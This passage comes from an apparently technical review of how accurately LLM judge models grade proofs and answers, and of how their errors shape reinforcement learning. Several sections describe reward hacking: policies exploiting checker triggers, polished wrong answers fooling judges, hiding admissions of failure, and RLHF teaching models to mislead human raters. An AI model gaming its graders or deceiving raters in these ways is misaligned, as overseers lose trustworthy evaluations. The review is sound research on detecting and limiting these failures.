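Much of the gap probably comes from how Kong and colleagues chose their proofs. They had an earlier model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. For example, a model that judges 97% of easy proofs and 70% of hard ones correctly would score about 90% on a set in which a quarter of the proofs are hard. It would score 70% if the easy proofs were removed.

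This filter would also remove an invalid proof that the earlier model accepted every time, and such a proof may contain the kind of error that other judge models miss too. The cases that remain are therefore not simply the hardest ones.

The mathematics in VerifierBench is also harder, with problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams, whereas most of the Open Proof Corpus is at high-school level. VerifierBench counts a proof with one small slip as incorrect. If a judge model flags the slip but reasonably accepts the proof because the slip is minor, that is a false acceptance on VerifierBench but not on the Open Proof Corpus.

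The difference in the share of valid proofs does not explain the gap. The error counts suggest that about half of the proofs in VerifierBench are valid. If the share were 36%, as in the Open Proof Corpus test set, GPT-5.5's rates would give an accuracy of 75% and Claude Opus 4.8's would give 59%, both still far below 90.8%.

The share of proofs that are valid affects which judge model looks better. Claude Opus 4.8 misses most of the invalid proofs, but its accuracy is higher than GPT-5.5's whenever more than about two thirds of the proofs are valid. If 90% were valid, Claude Opus 4.8 would reach about 91% accuracy, which could be mistaken for human-level performance, and GPT-5.5 would reach only 78%.

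Unbalanced training labels can also shift a judge model's criterion. Kong and colleagues trained their own judge model and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs. Adding more expert labels, most of them for invalid proofs, raised its rejection of invalid proofs from 72.1% to 79.8% but lowered its acceptance of valid proofs from 66.1% to 56.8%. These rates give a d′ of 1.00 both times, so the extra labels made the judge stricter but no better at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. The team then added about 1,200 valid proofs, made by repairing flawed ones with the experts' suggestions. Acceptance of valid proofs rose to 81.4%, rejection of invalid ones was 77.0%, and d′ rose to 1.63.

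### Which errors judge models miss

Kong and colleagues classified the mistakes of GPT-5.5 and Intern-S2-Preview-35B. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as errors.

Of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 74 contained a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap, a circular argument or a false claim. Another 25 had a structural error, meaning the argument was incomplete or referred to an earlier step incorrectly. Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs with a similar mix of errors. Reasoning errors may be more common in the dataset, so these counts don't show that such errors are harder to detect than others.

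Only 2 of GPT-5.5's 94 failures when writing proofs were structural errors, so a model that rarely makes a kind of error can still miss it in someone else's proof. Still, on 31 problems that Kong and colleagues used to test both writing and judging, the models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, so the correlation between writing and the overall judging score was only 0.21.

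A judge model can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, as human experts sometimes do. To measure this, Kong and colleagues used another language model to compare each judge's list of errors with the experts' notes. A judge earned full credit for a rejection if it identified every relevant error, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed lesser ones or added minor false complaints, and 0.5 if it missed the main problem. On average, the judge models' score on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points under this stricter test.

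GPT-5.5's score fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 37.9% to 35.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a proof, but when it did, it had usually found the recorded flaw. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 credit per correct rejection, which could mean that it nearly always found the fatal error or that it missed the main problem in up to half of those rejections. Because a rejection for the wrong reason still earns half credit, the drop of 12.3 points understates how often judge models reject for the wrong reason.

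### How an added explanation changes the verdict

It is hard to measure how much a proof's wording persuades a judge model, because without the text the model has nothing to assess. Questions with short answers allow a cleaner test, since researchers can keep the answer fixed and change only the explanation. Cai and colleagues did this in the October 2026 experiment described in the first section, using questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that often lead models to report things that are not there.

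GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions and got 96 wrong. Each judge model saw the image, the question and the answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers then repeated the test with text added to the same answers. Some of this text was an ordinary justification or reasoning trace, and some used one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or appeals to authority. As controls, the researchers added either empty phrases that sounded like analysis or a reasoning trace for a different question. The table gives averages over the 14 judge models.

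| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| Empty phrases | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 |
| Reasoning for another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 |

An ordinary justification increased judge models' leniency about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Average d′ did not clearly change, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

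The judge models accepted more wrong answers only when the extra text supported the answer. Empty phrases made them slightly stricter. Rhetoric didn't seem to matter, since across the 41 techniques, ratings of how rhetorical the arguments were did not correlate with the increase in wrong answers accepted.

When wrong answers came with a plausible explanation, a judge model accepted 36–39% of those it had previously called "definitely incorrect". It accepted only 10% when they came with empty phrases.

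Judge models can also be misled about questions they can answer correctly. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, they gave the right answer 93.2% of the time when asked directly. They rejected 84% of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only 77% of those that came with a persuasive one.

Two judge models did not become more lenient on the main set. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its criterion moved slightly towards rejection, by almost the same amount for empty phrases as for real explanations, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect on the criterion. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at separating right from wrong answers, with d′ rising by 0.22 to 0.50. Empty phrases raised d′ by 0.29, so the improvement may not have come from the content of the explanations. GPT-5.6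 Luna still accepted more than 60% of wrong answers, and it became more lenient on a second set of questions.

These results may not fully carry over to proofs, because an image gives the judge model evidence independent of the explanation, while in a proof the argument is itself the evidence.

### Long reasoning with weak and strong judge models

That experiment used short explanations, but Tu, Ni and Bi tested full reasoning traces in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (April 2026). Ten judge models assessed answers to factual and mathematical questions, first without and then with the reasoning trace behind each answer. They replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without any reasoning of their own. An "uncertain" reply could therefore mean doubt rather than a belief that the answer was wrong.

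The next table covers factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Tu and colleagues report mistakes as shares of all answers. The table instead shows them as shares of the wrong answers or of the correct answers, with d′ calculated from those shares. Each cell gives the figure without the trace, then with it.

| Model that answered | Judge model | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | d′ |
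|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

Weak judge models such as Qwen3-8B accepted most answers when given the reasoning. One question was who the girl is in the music video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The reasoning trace gave the wrong album for the song, then made a consistent but wrong argument for another woman, and the weak judge accepted the answer.

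Stronger judge models accepted fewer of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers when they saw its reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong models can use the reasoning as evidence, but judging by these rates, the models seem to have mostly become stricter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the answer key 84.0% of the time with the reasoning and 75.8% without it, but about 77% of the answers were wrong, so almost any increase in strictness would have raised agreement. It also rejected many correct answers that it had accepted without the reasoning, and its d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, fell.

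The traces from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge model that saw them, including the strong ones. With these traces, GPT-4o accepted seven in eight wrong answers, up from about one in six. Its d′ fell by about two, which means it became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, beyond any shift in its criterion. Tu and colleagues suspect that even DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong traces were well structured and highly plausible, but they did not test this directly.

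The pattern was weaker in mathematics. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, Qwen3-8B accepted 53% of the wrong answers when it was not shown the reasoning and 84% when it was. GPT-4o accepted 1 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 6 with it.

Tu and colleagues tested how much coherence matters by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing any of the answers. When the statements came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Since 44.8% of the answers were correct, it must have rejected at least 59% of the correct ones. The same statements at the end lowered its acceptance rate only to 39.2%. Replacing them with false statements usually lowered acceptance further, but increasing the number of false statements did not consistently strengthen the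 effect.

GPT-4o therefore reacted strongly to an interruption that does not affect whether an answer is right. A judge model that penalises clumsy writing this heavily will tend to favour a smooth wrong argument over a disjointed correct one.

### Judging their own work

Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs, as well as their own, on the Open Proof Corpus. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate on their own proofs, with o3 lowest at 76.9%. Qwen3-235B was the exception.

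Harder proofs do not explain this, because the other three judge models were all more accurate on o3's proofs than o3 was. The same is true of proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. This is plausible, since whatever led a model to write a false step may also lead it to accept that step when judging. But the accuracy figures do not separate false acceptances from false rejections, and splitting the 292 proofs by the model that wrote them leaves few for each comparison.

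Tu and colleagues found that a model was no more lenient when judging an answer as its own. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its factual answers when it judged each one immediately after giving it, and 61.7% when it judged answers and traces from Qwen3-8B as if they came from elsewhere. The reasoning seems to have influenced the verdict equally in both cases.

### Agreement on averages and on single proofs

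A judge model can rank other models well and still be unreliable when grading a single proof. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Across 14 models, the correlation between its average grades and those of human experts was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. For 170 systems developed inside Google, the correlation was 0.87.

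In another test, models graded 1,000 individual solutions as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect, without references or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the right category 54.0% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 44.3% of the time. Guessing would give about 25%.

The missing references and guidelines explain some of this difference, but averaging matters too. If a grader's error on a single proof has a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation falls to about 0.37 points for an average over 30 proofs, provided the errors are independent. Correlation also ignores constant leniency, so a grader whose only error was to give every model one extra point would still have a correlation of 1. Luong and colleagues found that their grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes penalised correct but unusual solutions, so they recommend human checks for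 individual results.

Gonzalez and colleagues found similar leniency in QEDBench, which compared seven judge models with experts on university-level proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges' average scores exceeded the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if the experts also failed every proof that Maverick failed, Maverick would have passed 22.5 of the 32.3 proofs per 100 that the experts failed. Its false acceptance rate was therefore at least about 70%.

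The most recent of these comparisons is also the most favourable. In October 2026, Hasan and colleagues had a panel of olympiad medallists grade 50 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had already graded. The medallists saw the reference solution but not the model's scores. They agreed with the model's verdict on 48 of the proofs and judged that it had wrongly rejected the other two. Whenever the exact scores differed, the model's was lower.

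The reference solution may contribute little to a judge model's accuracy. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave judge models the official solution, the models' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points, and GPT-5's hardly changed.

The medallists upheld all 36 proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol had accepted, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 8% of such proofs are wrong. This estimate assumes that the medallists missed no errors, and it applies to a sample with equal numbers of proofs scored 5, 6 and 7, not to the natural mix. The medallists judged only 12 of the 50 proofs wrong. Unlike Kong and colleagues, who selected hard-to-judge cases for VerifierBench, Hasan and colleagues did not select proofs for being hard to judge.

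## What wrong labels do when they are used as rewards

If a developer uses verdicts only to measure a model, a false acceptance makes the model's score slightly too high. If the developer uses them as rewards, training makes the accepted outputs more common, including the wrong ones. The damage depends more on which outputs are misjudged than on how many.

### How errors change the learning signal

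Gupta and Joshi describe a checker's mistakes with two rates. The false acceptance rate, ρ⁺, is the chance that a wrong output gets a reward of 1. The false rejection rate, ρ⁻, is the chance that a correct output gets a reward of 0. Let r* be the reward that a perfect checker would give, either 1 or 0. The real checker's average reward is then:

average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r*

This is ρ⁺ for wrong outputs and 1 − ρ⁻ for correct ones. The difference is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often. The rater from the first section, who accepts 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, has a J of 0.75.

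Unlike d′, J changes with leniency. When that rater's criterion falls by 0.4, J drops to 0.65. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same d′, but their J values were 0.52 and 0.34.

These errors affect training through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces responses whose reward is above their group's mean. Suppose 40% of the responses to a problem are correct. With a perfect checker, the mean reward is 0.40, so correct responses are 0.60 above the mean and wrong ones 0.40 below it. With the rater described earlier, the mean is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 0.50, so correct responses are on average 0.45 above the mean and wrong ones 0.30 below it.

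Both distances shrink by the same factor, J, to 0.75 times what they were. False acceptances raise the average reward of wrong responses, but they also raise the group's mean, and subtracting the mean cancels the common part. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction. Training therefore still favours correct responses as long as J is positive.

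Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into an equation for p, the share of wrong responses, as training goes on:

dp/dt = −ηJ[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

The constant η sets the overall speed of learning. If J is positive, p falls towards 0. If J is 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1. A checker with a J of 0.2 would take five times as long as a perfect one to reach the same result. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Their argument assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong response.

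### Experiments with random errors

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how many rewards can be wrong at random before training fails. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an answer key. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the reward of every response, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. J was therefore 0.2. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were right. With half of the questions reversed, J was 0 and training failed, as the theory predicts.

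A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, did much worse, falling to 0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning ability, and say that it is mainly models that already reason well that tolerate noise.

The Qwen result is also weaker evidence for tolerance than it looks, because most of the improvement from 5% didn't depend on correct labels. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy still peaked at 70.2% before the responses grew so long that they ran out of space. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. That model could reconstruct the rest of more than half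 the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, so it had probably seen many of them before.

Tests on programming problems avoid part of this difficulty. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and reversed the test results for whole groups of responses. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30%, it was about two points below that score. The margins of error allow for larger losses, up to about three points at 20%.

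Reversing single responses did more harm than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with single reversals and 0.891 with whole groups, against 0.900 without errors. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every result in it, so if this happens to 10% of groups, the other 90% outweigh them and the average signal is 80% of its normal size. A single reversal changes how the responses in a group compare with one another. Lv and colleagues had expected single reversals to matter less, but they used an older algorithm that does not compare responses within a group.

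Random errors can also lower the final result, not just delay it. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) studied random reversals under a fixed training budget. According to Gupta and Joshi, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model. Part of the loss may come from the set-up, which omitted a usual limit on the size of each update. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen models stayed behind on grade-school problems even with much more computing power per problem.

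The kind of random error also matters a little. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues on programming tasks, accuracy was 20.8% without label errors. At a J of 0.3, it was 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

### Why polished wrong answers are different

Plausible errors in a response fool a checker systematically rather than at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines a checker's error as random if, given whether the response is correct, the error is independent of the question and the response. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the question or response, such as its format. The policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing a property that leads the checker to accept the response.

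Suppose a judge model accepts 95% of correct answers, 5% of plainly wrong ones and 60% of polished wrong ones. The table shows the results for two problems. "Push" is the average reward for each kind of answer minus the group's mean reward, before dividing by the standard deviation.

| Kind of answer | Accepted | Share, easier problem | Push | Share, hard problem | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
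| Correct | 95% | 40% | +0.46 | 5% | +0.77 |
| Plainly wrong | 5% | 45% | −0.44 | 80% | −0.13 |
| Polished but wrong | 60% | 15% | +0.11 | 15% | +0.42 |

On the easier problem, the mean reward is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.60, or about 0.49. Polished wrong answers average 0.60, which is above the mean, so training makes them more likely. On the hard problem, the mean is only about 0.18, and the push towards polished wrong answers is about four times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it about five times as large.

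In general, training reinforces a kind of wrong answer when the checker's acceptance rate for it is higher than the group's mean reward. A judge model that catches 40% of polished errors still accepts the other 60%, so on a hard problem it rewards polished errors more than most of what the policy writes.

Measured by J, the labels are better on the hard problem, even though using them as rewards pushes a model harder towards polished errors. On the easier problem, the judge model accepts about 19% of all wrong answers, so J is about 0.76. On the hard problem, it accepts only about 14% because more of the wrong answers are plainly wrong, so J rises to about 0.81.

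If the policy produces some correct answers, each one still gets a bigger push than each polished wrong answer. In a simple model where each kind of answer spreads in proportion to its push, polished wrong answers to the hard problem grow from 15% to about 34% of responses. They decline only after the mean reward passes 0.60, when about 40% of responses are correct.

Real training may go worse than this. If 5% of answers are correct, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in those groups the polished errors are the most likely to be rewarded. Polished errors are also three times as common as correct answers at the start, so they receive more reinforcement in total.

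Correcting for known error rates does not solve the problem. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate how often the checker reverses a reward and adjust the learning signal to compensate. If errors are random, dividing the signal by J restores its normal size. But a correction that assumes a single false acceptance rate treats all wrong answers alike. In the example above, dividing by J would slightly increase the push towards polished wrong answers.

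### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, which a program can always compute correctly. They altered the program so that it made one kind of mistake, trained two models with it, and measured their true accuracy afterwards. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Mistake added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
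|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a keyword that fits sound working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with a keyword tied to a bad habit | 0.6% | 2.0% |

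Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning, because the models could find another way to present a correct answer. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage, with accuracy levelling off well below normal in some cases and collapsing in others.

The near misses in the fifth row most resemble plausible errors. After about 50 training steps, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer because the models had learned to give answers close to the right number. Almost every response in a group then received the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from. Accuracy stayed above its starting point because getting close to the answer takes some of the same skill as getting it right.

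In the collapse, the keyword came with a style of working in which the model made up its results. Rewarding the keyword spread the whole style. To predict which triggers would do this, Egashira and colleagues measured how a trigger relates to true correctness:

C = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger

The true advantage is the advantage GRPO would calculate using rewards from a perfect checker. C is negative if outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than others in their group. The experiment trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two phrases had almost the same negative C, but accuracy fell to 2% with the one that appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, while the one that appeared in 5.9% did little harm and accuracy reached 89%. Phrases with a positive C usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at the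 start.

The rule about the mean reward predicts the average direction of an update, but not which outputs will be most common at the end of training. The checker accepted every output with the harmless rare phrase, so by this rule training should have reinforced the phrase. But correct answers earned the same reward and were more common, so they probably displaced those outputs. On a hard problem, polished errors may be more common than correct answers, so they are less likely to be displaced in this way.

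The triggers in the table also worked every time, whereas raters and judge models catch some plausible errors. When the most harmful keyword worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training was close to normal. This fits the rule, since an acceptance rate of one half is below the mean once most responses earn a reward. But some plausible errors get past a judge model almost every time. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, more than half of the omissions got past a judge model in all five attempts, so pooling its verdicts would not have caught them.

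A checker with a low error rate at the start of training can still harm a model. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses only above the right number, or only below it, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate. They seem to have learned to overestimate or underestimate from these one-sided errors.

Mixing in some correct labels can limit the damage. With a perfect checker on one training step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside sound reasoning.

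Arithmetic with planted errors is far simpler than grading proofs, but Gupta and Joshi report similar failures with real judge models:

- With a judge model that a generic opening phrase could fool, about 94% of the policy's outputs became little more than such a phrase.
- With another judge model, 5 of 10 training runs on competition problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.
- With a reward model that scored each step, 43% of the policy's gain in reward vanished when its responses were rephrased.

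The last result is closest to the problem of polished proofs. Rephrasing should not change whether a step is valid, so much of the gain must have come from wording that the reward model scored highly. People can easily spot the first two failures because an empty answer looks wrong. Wrong answers are harder to spot when a policy has learned more convincing wording, so people may approve more of them than before training.

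### When an imperfect label is good enough

Papers seem to disagree about whether noisy labels matter, mostly because they studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while another paper in the survey by Gupta and Joshi calls noisy data destructive. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, drawing new reversals each time a problem came up, and they say this does not represent a checker with persistent blind spots. The other paper replaced entries in the answer key with wrong answers the model itself had given, so the same mistakes were rewarded every time. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

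Plesner and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary labelling, in which they replaced the program tests with a judge model that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 from running the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which of their errors caused the damage.

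A wrong entry in an answer key reinforces a mistake only if the policy already tends to make that mistake. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls wrong labels that do this "active" and the others "inactive". Suppose the right answer is 14 but the key lists 12. If none of eight responses gives 12, they all earn 0, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. If two of them give 12, each of those two gets a value of about +1.73, as in the first section's example, and training reinforces the mistake.

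Even wrong labels that reward a model's common mistakes do limited harm when they are rare. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Accuracy in most settings stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the labels replaced. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70% replaced, but Llama learned the wrong labels almost as fast as the right ones.

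One likely reason for this tolerance is that a wrong answer key rewards one answer to one problem, so the policy learns little it can apply to other problems. But a judge model that overlooks unproved existence claims rewards the same gap in every proof where it appears. A few per cent of such errors could therefore matter more than a much larger share of random errors.

It is still unclear how accurate a judge model must be. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judge models that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. GPT-5's accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus, about 90%, is between these values, but the thresholds may not apply to proofs. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion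 parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

### Right answers with invalid proofs

Rewarding correct final answers can reward bad reasoning even when the answer key has no mistakes. If the aim is valid reasoning, every right answer with an invalid proof is a false acceptance. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 18.8% of solutions with the right answer on MATH and 32.2% on OlympiadBench. The rate was lower on grade-school problems and higher on Omni-MATH. They see this as a limitation of rewarding only final answers.

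Newer models make this mistake at very different rates. Dekoninck and colleagues report that, on competition problems from 2025, only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof, although its final answers were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This percentage may cover all of o3's answers or only those with the right result, but in either case roughly 30–40% of its right answers had invalid proofs. Grading against an answer key would give both models similar rewards, despite the large difference in their reasoning.

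Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions. Sixty have the right answer and a valid proof, 30 have the right answer and an invalid proof, and 10 have the wrong answer. As a test of reasoning, the answer key accepts all 60 valid solutions but also 30 of the 40 invalid ones, so ρ⁺ is 0.75 and J is only 0.25. If the errors were random, training would still slowly favour valid proofs over the rest.

But these errors are systematic. The mean reward is 0.90, so every solution with the right answer is reinforced by the same amount, +0.10, whether or not its proof is valid. Training suppresses only the ten solutions with wrong answers. If valid and invalid proofs with the right answer become more common at the same rate, a third of the solutions will still have invalid proofs when all the answers are right. Every reward is then 1, so the policy learns nothing more from the answer key.

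The invalid share could also grow if a shortcut is easier to learn than the intended method. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which a model should find a general rule, but the checker tests only whether its answers fit the given cases. After training, one model listed the answers for up to 74% of the hard puzzles without finding a rule.

Comparing o3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot show that rewarding answers caused o3's invalid proofs, because the two models differ in many other ways. The harm also depends on how often bad reasoning reaches the right answer. This happens often with yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and less often when the answer is a large number.

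A model that also judges the reasoning can reveal some of these cases. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model judged the policy's reasoning during training, while an automatic checker compared the policy's final answers with a key. The two agreed on 85–90% of responses, and the disagreements included right answers that the teacher rejected. Some of those rejections were probably the teacher's mistakes, since a teacher that judged reasoning less reliably agreed with the checker less often.

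## How training on approval makes errors harder to see

Training on raters' verdicts changes the mix of errors as well as their number. The policy loses reward for errors that raters notice, so it makes fewer of them, but training does little to reduce the errors they miss. The remaining errors are harder to find on average, even if the raters are as skilled as before.

### What a rising approval rate can hide

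Suppose a policy writes 100 proofs, of which 40 are correct, 40 contain an obvious error and 20 contain a subtle one. A rater accepts 95% of the correct proofs, 10% of those with an obvious error and 70% of those with a subtle one. Training then removes most of the obvious errors. The table compares two ways this could happen.

| | Before training | Obvious errors give way to correct proofs | Obvious errors give way to subtle ones |
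|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Proofs with an obvious error | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Proofs with a subtle error | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| Proofs the rater accepts | 56 | 86 | 77 |
| Share of wrong proofs rejected | 70% | 42% | 35% |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | 32% | 17% | 51% |

In both cases the rater accepts far more proofs and rejects a smaller share of the wrong ones. But in one case an accepted proof is more likely to be correct than before, while in the other it is as likely to be wrong as right. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell which case applies.

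Training on approval can also remove the surface cues that raters rely on. An admission of failure is probably the most reliable cue, but a rater who gives yes-or-no verdicts rejects every proof that contains one. If the same rater accepts 20% of wrong proofs that are presented as finished, the model gets more reward by hiding a failure than by admitting it. If raters penalise the word "clearly" where it stands in for an argument, the model can avoid the penalty by supplying the missing argument or by writing a false one. A cue that worked on one version of a model may therefore fail on the next.

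### The main experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured both approval and correctness before and after training. They used models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and two tasks that have settled answers but do not involve proofs:

- In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice.
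- In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

The team trained two question-answering policies. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' responses. The team had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so it rewarded the programming policy for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

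Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing website judged the answers, with the passage in view and three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody judged the same question twice. The raters did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

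| Task and reward | Change in approval | Rater error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up making more mistakes than if they had tossed a coin.

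These figures also show whether the raters became more lenient or less able to tell right from wrong. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, and let H and F be the shares of correct and wrong outputs that raters accept. Then:

approval = pH + (1 − p)F

error rate = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F

approval − error rate = p(2H − 1)

Since p hardly moved, changes in the last line come mainly from H. The difference rose by 2.0 points with the general reward, fell by 0.1 in programming and fell by 9.6 with the task-specific reward. Raters therefore accepted correct outputs about as often as before, or less often, while accepting many more wrong ones. Greater leniency alone would have raised both rates, so raters must have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. This resembles the last column of the first table, where subtle errors replace obvious ones.

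Chance is an unlikely explanation. Each false acceptance rate comes from roughly 100 wrong outputs, so the differences have a margin of error of about 13 points, and all three exceed it. A few gullible raters can't explain the result either, because the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. The raters also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

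Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had raters judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that most of the harm came from the flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the outputs changed

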